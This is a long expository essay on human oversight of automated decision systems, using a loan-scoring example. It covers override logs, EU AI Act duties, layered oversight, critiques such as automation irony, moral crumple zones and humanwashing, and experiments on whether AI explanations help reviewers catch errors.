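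*Override records* need more than a count. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work that people share with AI agents, keeps the original output, the exact change, the result, the reviewer, the reason and any policy that applied. The record can also show whether the reviewer kept the underlying decision. An officer who softens the wording of a refusal letter and one who approves the loan have both edited the output, but only the second disagreed with the system. Many wording changes suggest that the system expresses its decisions badly, while many reversals suggest that the decisions are wrong. Because these records name the reviewer, a manager could also use them to find officers who override "too often", and officers who expect that will override less.

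*Model documentation* describes a model's training data, tests and known limits. An officer could learn from it that the supplier never tested the score on people who had recently arrived from abroad. Under the AI Act, authorities can demand the full technical documentation, but the deployer is entitled only to instructions for use.

*Public registers* let outsiders find out that a system exists. Amsterdam and Helsinki have published registers of their algorithms since 2020. The AI Act creates an EU database in which providers must register most systems for uses such as lending and hiring. Public authorities must also register their use of such a system, but private companies need not. The refused applicant could therefore look up the scoring product without learning which lenders use it.

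*Impact assessments* take place before a system is used. Canadian federal agencies fill in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places a system at one of four levels according to its likely effects, and they publish the results. At the higher levels, a person must make the final decision.

The AI Act's counterpart is the fundamental rights impact assessment. Lenders that use AI to score people's creditworthiness must carry one out, as must public bodies and private providers of public services for most high-risk uses. Most private employers that rank candidates with AI do not have to. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the assessment covers the groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, and how the deployer will implement human oversight. The deployer must also update the assessment when circumstances change and send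 the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 27* page. A lender only has to describe its oversight, so it could meet this duty without the evidence that Green wants.

*Independent audits* compare the records with what happens in practice. An auditor could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the address, or trace a sample of missed payments back to the applicants' banks. The second check might well find the false record in the refused applicant's file. However, the AI Act does not require an outside audit of the lender's product, because it lets providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance.

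*Complaint channels* bring in facts that the lender doesn't have. Laux noted in 2023 that critics had faulted the draft AI Act for giving individuals no procedural rights. The final Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority. A single complaint about a false payment entry may lead only to a corrected file, but ten that trace back to the same data supplier point to a common cause.

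### Three layers of oversight

Records help only if someone is responsible for reading them. Gaube and colleagues divide that job into at least three layers. In *real-time oversight*, a person such as the loan officer checks single outputs and can stop or change them before they do harm. In *systemic oversight*, developers or other specialists study many cases together and can retrain the system or change how people work with it. In *compliance oversight*, someone enforces laws and contracts, for instance by demanding that the supplier retrain the model.

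The layers depend on each other. An officer who keeps seeing the same fault can report it to the systemic layer, which can warn the other officers. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar exchange in air traffic control. If controllers in several sectors report similar problems, specialists can check logs of the wind estimates and route calculations to find out why the predictions were wrong.

They developed a template to help organisations plan all this. An organisation first describes the task, the AI system, its users and the setting they work in. For each layer, it then records the purpose of the oversight, the tools, the people and their authority, and the reporting lines. Last, it sets out how each layer monitors the system, assesses risks, decides and intervenes.

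Gaube and colleagues tried the template on four cases, one of them a system that assesses recorded job interviews. The system transcribes each applicant's answers and gives a suitability score from 0 to 100%. Poor sound leads to transcription errors, which can lower the score, and the errors are worse for applicants whose first language is not English. The three layers look like this:

| Layer | Person | What they monitor | What they can do |
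|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Sound quality and transcription errors for each applicant | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
| Systemic | Technician | Technical benchmarks and differences in scores between groups | Warn the others or stop the scoring |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Whether reported problems amount to unfairness | Warn the others, stop the scoring or propose remedies |

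Filling in the template revealed a risk that two overseers would share responsibility and neither would feel obliged to act. On the completed form, the technician and the compliance officer can both stop the scoring at their own discretion. If scores for non-native speakers start to fall, each could reasonably wait for the other. The form also shows that the hiring manager has to fill posts quickly while checking every applicant's score, a kind of conflict that weakens a reviewer's intentions.

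The framework's own co-authors completed the templates. The exercise makes it plausible that writing roles down exposes gaps, but it did not measure whether organisations that do so make fewer errors.

### A pattern in the override log

Suppose the lender's officers have reviewed 1,000 refusals, and somebody in the systemic layer sorts the override log by whether the applicant had a new address:

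| | Refusals | Overturned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New address | 300 | 45 | 15% |
| No new address | 700 | 14 | 2% |
| All | 1,000 | 59 | 5.9% |

If ten officers each handled 100 of these files, a typical officer saw about 30 refusals with a new address and overturned four or five of them, along with one or two of the others. Spread over several weeks, that would hardly attract attention. The difference is obvious in the combined log, where officers overturned 45 of the 300 refusals with a new address. About 18 would be expected if the address had nothing to do with overrides.

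Chance is a very unlikely explanation. If both groups had the same underlying rate of 5.9%, the standard error of the difference between them, which measures how much it would typically vary by luck, would be:

√[0.059 × 0.941 × (1/300 + 1/700)] ≈ 0.016

That is 1.6 percentage points. The observed difference is 13 points, or about eight times as much.

The log therefore gives reason to suspect the address rule, but doesn't prove it wrong. One lenient officer might account for 40 of the 45 overrides, which the reviewers' names would show. Or people who move house might more often have mix-ups in their payment records, and then the recorded reasons would be about payments, not addresses. If the overrides come from many officers who give the address as their reason, the lender has good grounds to test the score without the penalty.

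What the log cannot show is how many wrong refusals nobody overturned. Assuming that officers never overturn a correct refusal, the figures depend on two unknowns:

share overturned = share wrong × share of wrong refusals that officers catch

The same log fits very different situations:

| | Overturned | Wrong refusals if officers catch all of them | Wrong refusals if officers catch half of those with a new address and a tenth of the others |
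|---|---|---|---|
| New address | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| No new address | 14 | 14 | 140 |

In the last column, most of the wrong refusals are in the group that looks almost free of errors. This could easily happen, because an officer can see that a new address is a weak reason to refuse someone but cannot tell a false missed payment from a real one. Without the new address, the refused applicant's file would probably count as a correct refusal.

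The lender can tell the two situations apart only by checking refusals that its officers let stand. There are 686 of these without a new address. Comparing a random 100 of them with the applicants' bank statements would reveal no errors in the first situation and about 18 in the second. This check would still miss people whom the system wrongly approved, because the log covers only refusals.

### Who can act on the records

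Critics object that records give nobody the power to change anything. Ananny and Crawford note that companies that trade in personal data have so far withstood calls for transparency, and that the public may only grow more cynical if a harmful practice continues after it is exposed. *Transparent to whom?* (Kemper and Kolkman, 2019) argues that algorithmic accountability requires a critical audience. Pamuk adds in *Beyond Transparency* that transparency and counterfactual explanations leave citizens dependent on experts and officials, and proposes explanations that would help the public scrutinise how those in power use algorithms.

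Defenders of the institutional view mostly accept this, and they give the people who read the records powers to act. Green gives the readers of an agency's report a veto, and Laux combines transparency with rights to complain and appeal. The AI Act's tools vary a good deal in what they let readers do. The EU database gives the refused applicant almost nothing to act on. The fundamental rights assessment goes to an authority that can investigate the lender, although the lender need not wait for the authority's approval.

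A harder objection is that the organisation under review writes most of the records. The lender describes its own risks, its managers decide what counts as an override, and the supplier certifies its own product. In Canada, an agency's answers to the questionnaire help determine whether a person must make the final decision.

Part of the reply is that software can record every event automatically and prevent later changes to the record. *ComplianceAtlas* treats manual or sample-based logging as a gap. Comparing records kept by different people can also reveal omissions or false entries. If 40 applicants complain about false payment entries and the override log contains none, an auditor knows what to investigate. A false statement in an impact assessment at least gives a regulator specific evidence against the lender.

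This depends on auditors whom the lender cannot influence. Besides rotation, Laux suggests that competition between oversight providers could improve their work. But if the lender chooses and pays the auditors, they may compete by being lenient, so competition is likely to help only where a regulator or another independent body appoints them.

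## The view that human review is a false safeguard

Green wants institutions to take over from individual reviewers because Green reads the evidence as showing that most people cannot do what oversight policies require. Other sceptics are more concerned that organisations use reviewers to justify a system, satisfy an inspector, take the blame or reassure customers. These objections need separate answers, because better training might make a loan officer more capable but would not stop the lender from blaming the officer for a software fault.

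### The tasks that automation leaves behind

The argument that people are unable to oversee automated systems predates modern AI. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) examined the work of people who supervise automated industrial plants and aircraft. Designers often see operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but leave them the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. The operators then have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

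Taking over from an automated system requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. The operator also lacks a feel for what the plant is currently doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, but an emergency leaves no time for that. An emergency also calls for unusual actions, which require more skill than normal operation.

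Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge sees a more serious irony when a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. She calls this "an impossible task" because, if the computer works faster and weighs more factors, the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

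The lender may face the same problem in a few years. Its first officers assessed applicants by hand before the scoring system arrived, but their successors may never have decided a loan without a score. Bainbridge reported a similar concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills.

### A licence for flawed systems

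Green surveyed 41 policy documents and found three approaches to human oversight. Twenty documents restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people, and that they do harm by giving policymakers a false sense of security. An agency can then adopt a system it would otherwise have had to improve or reject.

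One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS risk scores when sentencing. The court knew of concerns about errors and bias, so it required a written list of them to accompany each score and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because, it said, the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because there is no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change any sentence, and if the score does change sentences, the court's concerns remain.

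Green also describes how an organisation can promote an algorithm's strengths, then answer criticism by pointing to human review. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the algorithm only a "second opinion" that a person would review.

The survey shows what policies contain, but not how many agencies would have rejected their systems without the promise of human review. *Loomis* is stronger evidence because the court's permission depended on judges' discretion, but it is a single case.

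### Proof by logged click

Koulu, who warned of an "empty procedural shell", explains why lawmakers find human oversight attractive despite its known weaknesses. Courts and agencies already act through people, so the requirement fits their existing procedures. Developers can easily build it into software, and organisations can easily prove compliance because the system records that somebody pressed a button.

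The lender could show an inspector 1,000 confirmed refusals, each with an officer's name and the time. If the officer had confirmed one every four seconds, the inspector would see that from the times. But if the officer took a minute over each one, the inspector couldn't tell whether the officer had read the file or just waited before clicking.

In *Human Control over Automation* (2020), Koulu calls the policy focus on human control "insufficient and misguided". Koulu also warns that once the law defines rights and duties in terms of human oversight, it becomes harder to question whether oversight works at all. The EU has since written such duties into the AI Act.

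This argument applies most strongly to inspections that check only whether a review took place. An inspector who also asked how many planted errors the officers had found would learn something about how well they catch errors, which the click doesn't show.

### The pilots of Flight 447

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines who is blamed after a failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technological system.

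Elish's main examples include Air France Flight 447, which left Rio de Janeiro for Paris in 2009 with 228 people on board. According to Work in Progress' *The limits of almost totally safe systems* (2017), the plane was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet about three and a half hours into the flight when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot could not work without those readings, so control passed to the two junior pilots in the cockpit. The plane also switched to a mode without its usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

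One pilot, probably in panic, pulled the stick back to climb, which made the problem worse because the way out of a stall is to lower the nose. The wings should have met the air at an angle of about 3 degrees. A stall occurs at 10, and the angle rose to 23. One pilot was now pushing forward while the other pulled back, and neither knew this because the controls gave them no physical feedback about what the other was doing.

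The stall warning added to the confusion. When the angle reached 41 degrees, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the ocean four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze, killing everyone on board.

French investigators listed several causes, including the crew's actions, their training and the feedback the system gave them. American news coverage focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this plane.

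Elish argues that the rules for certifying autopilots encourage this kind of blame. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. Yet both junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in planes that pilots monitor more than they fly, which gave them little of the practice that Bainbridge thought essential.

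The pilots did make serious errors, and Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall. Operators also do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish chose well-known accidents, which show how blame can be misplaced but not how often it is.

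### Humanwashing

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which a company makes its products sound better for the environment than they are. The paper argues that the phrase reassures people without specifying what the human does.

They trace the loop to engineers' diagrams of remotely operated machines. Information travels from the machine's sensors to a controller, and instructions travel back to the machine. A person who joins this loop can change what the machine does next. A loan refusal goes to the applicant and usually does not come back, so there is no loop for the loan officer to be in. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means informing them without expecting them to act. The phrase can therefore suggest that a person has control when they only receive information.

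Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person is supposed to have on decisions and whether there is evidence of that effect. If no effect is evident, they consider the claim of human oversight likely to be humanwashing.

These questions are more useful than the objection to the loop metaphor, because a lender could drop the metaphor and mislead applicants just as much by promising that "an officer reviews every refusal". The missing evidence may only mean that nobody has measured the effect. Wilson and colleagues do think that people and machines can complement each other if designers study how the combination works.

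### What the sceptics would change

The arguments point to different remedies:

| Argument | What should change |
|---|---|
| People cannot do the task | Automate fully where people only add errors, or redesign the task |
| Oversight rules license flawed systems | Ban some uses, and elsewhere require proof that oversight works before relying on it |
| Organisations can comply without real review | Judge review by its results, not by a record that it took place |
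| Reviewers take the blame | Move liability to the providers and deployers who control the system |
| "Human in the loop" is often a pretence | Make organisations show what the reviewer changes |

Sceptics propose different remedies. Elish leaves legal liability aside and suggests that certification should cover how people and machines interact. Green wants vendors and agency leaders to answer for harm, and would allow full automation only where an algorithm has proved trustworthy and the decision needs little individual judgement.

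Bainbridge recommends an automatic response to failures that develop within seconds, since nobody can diagnose them in time. If no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says the plant should not be built.

Fully automated lending in the EU would still involve people, because applicants could ask for human intervention under the GDPR's contract and consent exceptions.

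### Does one bad design condemn the others?

Bainbridge studied people who supervise a continuous process in which failures are rare and may need a response within minutes. A loan officer reviews separate files, and a refusal can usually wait a day. The officer may also have a bank statement that the scoring system never used, and could use it to spot a false payment record without being better than the system at predicting who will repay. But an officer who has only the system's data and tries to improve on its prediction does face Bainbridge's impossible task.

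Much of Bainbridge's paper proposes remedies. Operators could practise on simulators or control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. The lender could similarly have officers decide a few files each day without seeing the score. Bainbridge also argues that if operators have to check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient. The paper concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure.

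Green is less hopeful, but calls it an open empirical question how far better design could improve oversight. Green sees promise in asking reviewers for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's answer. Training helps less, because it reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

Suppose that 60 of the lender's 1,000 refusals are wrong. Under two invented ways of organising the review, the results might be:

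| | Wrong refusals overturned | Correct refusals overturned | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Officers reconsider the whole prediction | 30 | 45 | 30 + 45 = 75 |
| Officers check the deciding entry against a bank statement | 40 | 5 | 20 + 5 = 25 |

If both kinds of error matter equally, the lender should end the first kind of review and keep the second. The lender would learn nothing about the second by testing the first, even with the same officers.

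People's inability to review decisions effectively under one design does not show that every design will fail, but it does justify asking for evidence about each one. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely get to practise. A lender that bought a scoring system to save on staff may not want to pay for that training.

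### Oversight or its misuse?

Whether the legitimation argument counts against oversight itself depends on what an organisation gains legally by having a reviewer. Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to a decision with real human involvement, so the applicant loses the article's safeguards. California's rules have a similar exemption. Green's criticism is strongest here, because an organisation gains by adding a person, and a regulator may struggle to tell whether that person really reviews anything.

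Article 14 of the AI Act, by contrast, adds human oversight to a provider's other duties, and having a reviewer does not excuse the provider from them. The Act also prohibits some uses outright, although Green considered the list in the 2021 proposal minimal. A politician might still misuse Article 14 by citing it to calm fears about a bad system.

Green also argues that even perfect oversight would legitimise unjust systems, because it would remove the errors that critics can point to. Police facial recognition that never misidentified anyone, for example, would still expand surveillance. This is a good reason to decide whether a use is acceptable before discussing how to supervise it. But the argument applies to any safeguard that works, including the public review and approval that Green proposes, so it is not a reason to reject human review in particular.

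### What a person adds besides accuracy

Some defenders of human review think it has value even if it does not reduce errors. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) accept that reviewers may rely too much on a system or lack the time and knowledge to challenge it. They still see human oversight as a way to correct errors, hold somebody accountable and bring empathy into decisions.

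They argue that human review provides accountability because an AI system cannot be liable, whereas a person can compensate victims and be deterred by the threat of sanctions. Elish's account of Flight 447 shows the danger of relying on a person in this way, since the one closest to the failure may have had little control over it. Nor is a reviewer needed just to have somebody to sue, because the lender and its supplier are companies that the law can hold liable.

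The case for empathy is stronger. Corrêa and colleagues describe a teacher who talks to a student with poor marks and learns that the student has a learning disability or cares for siblings at home. The teacher can then extend a deadline or change the form of assessment. An automatic marking system that applied the same standard to everyone would miss these circumstances, even if it marked every answer correctly.

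For Koulu, the human element of legal decisions lies in discretion and in the encounter with the person who decides. Discretion lets a judge or official respond to circumstances that no rule foresaw. The encounter lets people feel heard. According to research by the psychologists Lind and Tyler, that feeling depends on being able to speak one's mind as well as on receiving written reasons. Others connect this with legitimacy and dignity. Koulu cites the philosopher John Danaher, who holds that legitimate procedures must let people participate in decisions and understand them, and the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who wants to protect what is "incomputable" about a person.

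Sceptics can reply that an officer who confirms a refusal without opening the file provides none of this, because they have neither used discretion nor heard the applicant. The applicant may even be worse off than with an openly automated decision if they see the officer's name on the letter and believe somebody has already considered their circumstances. An officer who listens politely but has no power to change the decision may also leave the applicant feeling heard without affecting the result.

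Koulu also concedes that many decisions need neither discretion nor an encounter. Courts and agencies already handle routine cases with standard solutions, and a human element is decisive in exceptional ones. The defence therefore gives the lender little reason to have an officer confirm every refusal, but a much better reason to let any applicant who disputes a refusal talk to someone with the authority to reverse it.

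Discretion makes decisions less consistent. An articulate applicant might win an exception that a shy one with the same history would not. Green points out that oversight policies ask for both consistent rules and individual discretion without acknowledging that the two conflict. But the refused applicant, who knows they paid on time, does not need an exception. An officer who listened and could correct the record would only have to apply the lender's own rule to the true facts.

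## Do explanations help reviewers catch errors?

An explanation helps a loan officer catch errors if the officer then rejects more of an AI system's wrong outputs without rejecting more of its right ones. Researchers call this appropriate reliance. They usually test it by giving participants a series of cases with an AI system's answers, showing some participants explanations as well, and comparing the two groups' results.

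### What counts as help

Suppose the lender's system makes 100 decisions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. With three invented sets of figures, the officers' results might be:

| | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 10 + 72 = 82 |
| Explanation that makes officers agree more often | 6 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 6 + 78 = 84 |
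| Explanation that helps officers tell right from wrong | 14 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 14 + 72 = 86 |

In the second row, the officers make more correct decisions than before but catch fewer errors. They have only become more willing to agree with the system, which raises their accuracy because the system is usually right. Readers can't see this from average accuracy unless researchers also report results separately for right and wrong outputs. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 measured the accuracy of final decisions, 13 measured overreliance and only eight measured underreliance.

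Questionnaires about trust or satisfaction are even less informative. Raees and Papangelis point out that people can express high trust in a system just because it agrees with them. An officer might find the explanations clear and useful but still approve and refuse the same applicants as before.

A stricter method asks people to decide before they see the AI's answer and then lets them revise. Researchers can then calculate two shares:

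relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

If an officer starts out wrong on 20 files where the system is right, and switches to the system's answer on 12 of them, the first share is 60%. If the officer starts out right on 10 files where the system is wrong, and keeps the original answer on four, the second share is 40%. An explanation that raises the first share and lowers the second has made the officer more likely to follow the system whether it is right or wrong.

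Neither share includes cases where the person and the system begin with the same wrong answer. The refused applicant's file is one such case, because an officer who believes the payment record would refuse the loan too. If an explanation prompted the officer to check the record and approve the loan, both shares would stay the same, but a simple count of overreliance would fall.

### The apartment with three bathrooms

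Readable models appeal partly because people should be able to see where the models go wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether they can in four online experiments with 3,800 people.

Participants estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood using a model that calculated prices from a simple formula. The model used either two inputs or eight, and people saw either the whole formula or only its result. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in answers came from how the researchers presented the model. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model.

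After ten practice apartments, each person with a model worked through 12 more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's formula added $350,000 per bathroom, or $1.05 million for all three, so its predicted price was far too high.

People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so they had understood it. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-input model's predictions, though following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see a formula corrected the model's prediction less than people who could not.

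Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had invented that apartment, so it had no true price. The result was similar for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw a formula estimated its price less accurately. The pattern also held in a second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices closer to the US average.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula's extra detail distracted people from the apartment itself, as their other two experiments suggest. In one, 1,000 people estimated every price before they heard about the model, and those who then saw its formula corrected the model's mistakes better than people had in the earlier experiments. In the other, the researchers showed some participants a note pointing out the apartment's odd layout, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. A loan officer busy comparing point values might overlook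 a bank statement in the same way.

### More agreement with good and bad advice

Explanations can also make people more willing to agree with an AI. Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge whether beer and book reviews were favourable, and to answer questions from a law school entrance test. Some saw the AI's answer with a confidence rating, and others also saw highlighted words as reasons for the answer. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) reports that people were generally more likely to accept the advice when it came with an explanation, whether or not the explanation was accurate.

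Two other experiments that Haag summarises concern lending. Bauer and colleagues (2023) asked people to invest in borrowers with the help of repayment predictions. Explanations changed how much weight people gave to different facts about a borrower, which sometimes led them to follow wrong predictions and do worse than people who saw only the prediction. Goyal and colleagues (2024) gave people loan predictions from a biased model. Explanations generally improved people's decisions but also brought them closer to the model's bias, which a lender looking only at average accuracy would have missed.

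In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people decided on eight loan requests. Feature attributions did not make their decisions more accurate, but counterfactuals did, even though people found them harder to understand. The counterfactuals worked by making people rely on the AI more when it was right, but a reviewer also needs to notice when it is wrong.

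### Clinicians and a biased model

Most of these experiments tested lay people, and experts might use explanations better. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states in 2022 and 2023. Each saw nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 to see only the predictions.

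Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Healthcare Dive reports that a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. In some cases, the researchers showed them predictions from a deliberately biased model, which lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, to about 62%. When the biased model's predictions came with explanations, accuracy was 2.3 points higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

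On average, the explanations gave clinicians little protection against the model's bias, even though they contained evidence of it. They highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model, and according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these included signs irrelevant to pneumonia, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this would have had good reason to distrust the prediction.

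A smaller study found that explanations added little even when the AI was helpful. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with its prediction, and then with both the prediction and highlighted areas. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the highlighting raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

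### The average across experiments

All these results come from systems that are older, and mostly much simpler, than today's best models. The most up-to-date overall estimate comes from Haag's meta-analysis, which combines 33 studies from 27 articles. It includes only tasks where each answer is right or wrong, so it doesn't cover tasks such as estimating apartment prices.

Haag measures effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much accuracy varies from person to person. People who saw an AI's answers with explanations did better than people who had no support by 0.52 standard deviations. If the standard deviation among the lender's officers were 10 percentage points, that would be a gain of about 5 points. Most of that gain comes from the answers themselves, since people who saw answers with explanations did better than people who saw the answers alone by only 0.09, or about 1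 point.

The small gain from explanations depends partly on weaker studies. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted the result, and also compared types of explanation:

| Studies comparing AI with and without explanations | Gain from explanations | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | Yes |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | No |
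| Some concerns about bias | 0.11 | Yes |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | Yes |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | Yes |
| Similar past cases | 0.07 | No |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | No |

Without the studies at high risk of bias, the average falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. The differences between the three types of explanation in the lower rows were small enough to be due to chance, so they are not a good reason for the lender to choose feature attributions. Cau and Spano's better result for counterfactuals may therefore reflect their particular task and design.

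The meta-analysis measures accuracy, so it can't establish whether explanations help people catch errors. A gain of 0.09 could come from people being more willing to agree with the AI, as in the second row of the invented example. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment from November 2026, examined responses to right and wrong advice separately. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 when it gave separate advice for each kind of input. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. The paper cautions against reading the gain in appropriate reliance as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

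### Learning whether one was right

Most experiments give people little chance to learn when to trust an explanation. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 gave participants the correct answers during the main task.

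Berger and colleagues compared each pair of person and AI with whichever did better alone, a harder test than Haag's. People who see an explanation can do better than people who see only the AI's answer, yet still be less accurate than the AI by itself.

When people had explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the plausible range was −0.18 to 0.48. The estimated difference between the two conditions was 0.60, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.94. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations.

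This makes sense if people have to learn how to use explanations. An officer who finds out after every file whether the system was right may notice that "missed payment" is a reliable reason when the record comes from a bank, but not when it comes from a certain data supplier. Without this feedback, the officer can only judge whether the reason sounds sensible.

The evidence is still thin, though. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned who received feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked the study characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, and the direction of the result stayed the same, but they say only new experiments can show whether feedback is the cause. Only four of the 10 studies with feedback also tested explanations. In one of these, by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people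 more likely to accept advice in general, so feedback doesn't guarantee better judgement.

Loan officers get feedback about repayment late or not at all, but they can learn the same day whether a payment record was false. The EDPS recommends testing reviewers with planted errors, which could also train officers if they learned afterwards which ones they had missed.

### Why explanations often fail

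People may not read the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, then saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and made a final choice. This second step took less than five seconds in 44.8% of cases. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation missed it.

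Spillner and colleagues concede that they hid the instruction too well. Everyone's first choice in that task also matched the AI's suggestion, so they had little reason to read on. Across the whole study, people spent only a little over half as long on a suggestion when it matched their first choice as when it didn't. This habit is efficient as long as agreement means that both are right. But an officer who already believes the false payment record will read the explanation least carefully in the case where it could prompt a check.

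The participants still improved, from 65.5% correct on their first choices to 72.3% on their final ones. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases each person saw (73%), so participants ended up about as accurate as if they had always copied it.

Others may take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Bansal and colleagues' result fits this account, since even inaccurate explanations made people more accepting. The apartment experiments support it less clearly. In the first, people who saw the two-input formula were slightly more confident in the model than those who saw only the results of the eight-input one, but they didn't follow it more closely. In the second, the difference in confidence was not significant.

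Raees and Papangelis discuss work by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain by getting it right. For example, people are more careful about an email to their boss than about whether a tweet sounds positive. On this account, explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking take less effort than doing the task from scratch, the same condition that Fok and Weld set. A busy officer has no reason to use an explanation that takes as long to understand as the original file.

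Even an officer who reads everything carefully may learn nothing about whether the model's answer is true. The apartment formula showed exactly how much the model added for each bathroom, but people had to judge for themselves whether a buyer would pay that much for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment. The explanations given to clinicians had the same limit. They showed which areas influenced the model's answer, but the clinicians had to recognise that bone density was irrelevant.

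These accounts imply different remedies. A shorter explanation might help an officer who doesn't read the current one, but it wouldn't help an officer who reads "missed payment, −12" and has no bank statement to check it against.

### When explanations work better

Explanations are more promising when reviewers can check them against their own knowledge. Buçinca and colleagues (2020) had people judge whether meals contained more than a certain share of fat. The AI's explanations were pictures of similar meals, and Haag reports that these pictures helped people detect the AI's errors. One possible reason is that most people know enough about food to notice when a salad appears next to a plate of fried chicken. A loan officer would find it harder to see at a glance that ten past borrowers differ from the applicant in an important way.

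Pictures of similar cases can also mislead. In an experiment by Chiaburu and colleagues (2024), also summarised by Haag, example images helped people identify species of wild bees, especially in difficult photographs. But people shown the examples also tended to trust the AI blindly. Most people know far less about bees than about food, which may explain the difference, although neither experiment tested this.

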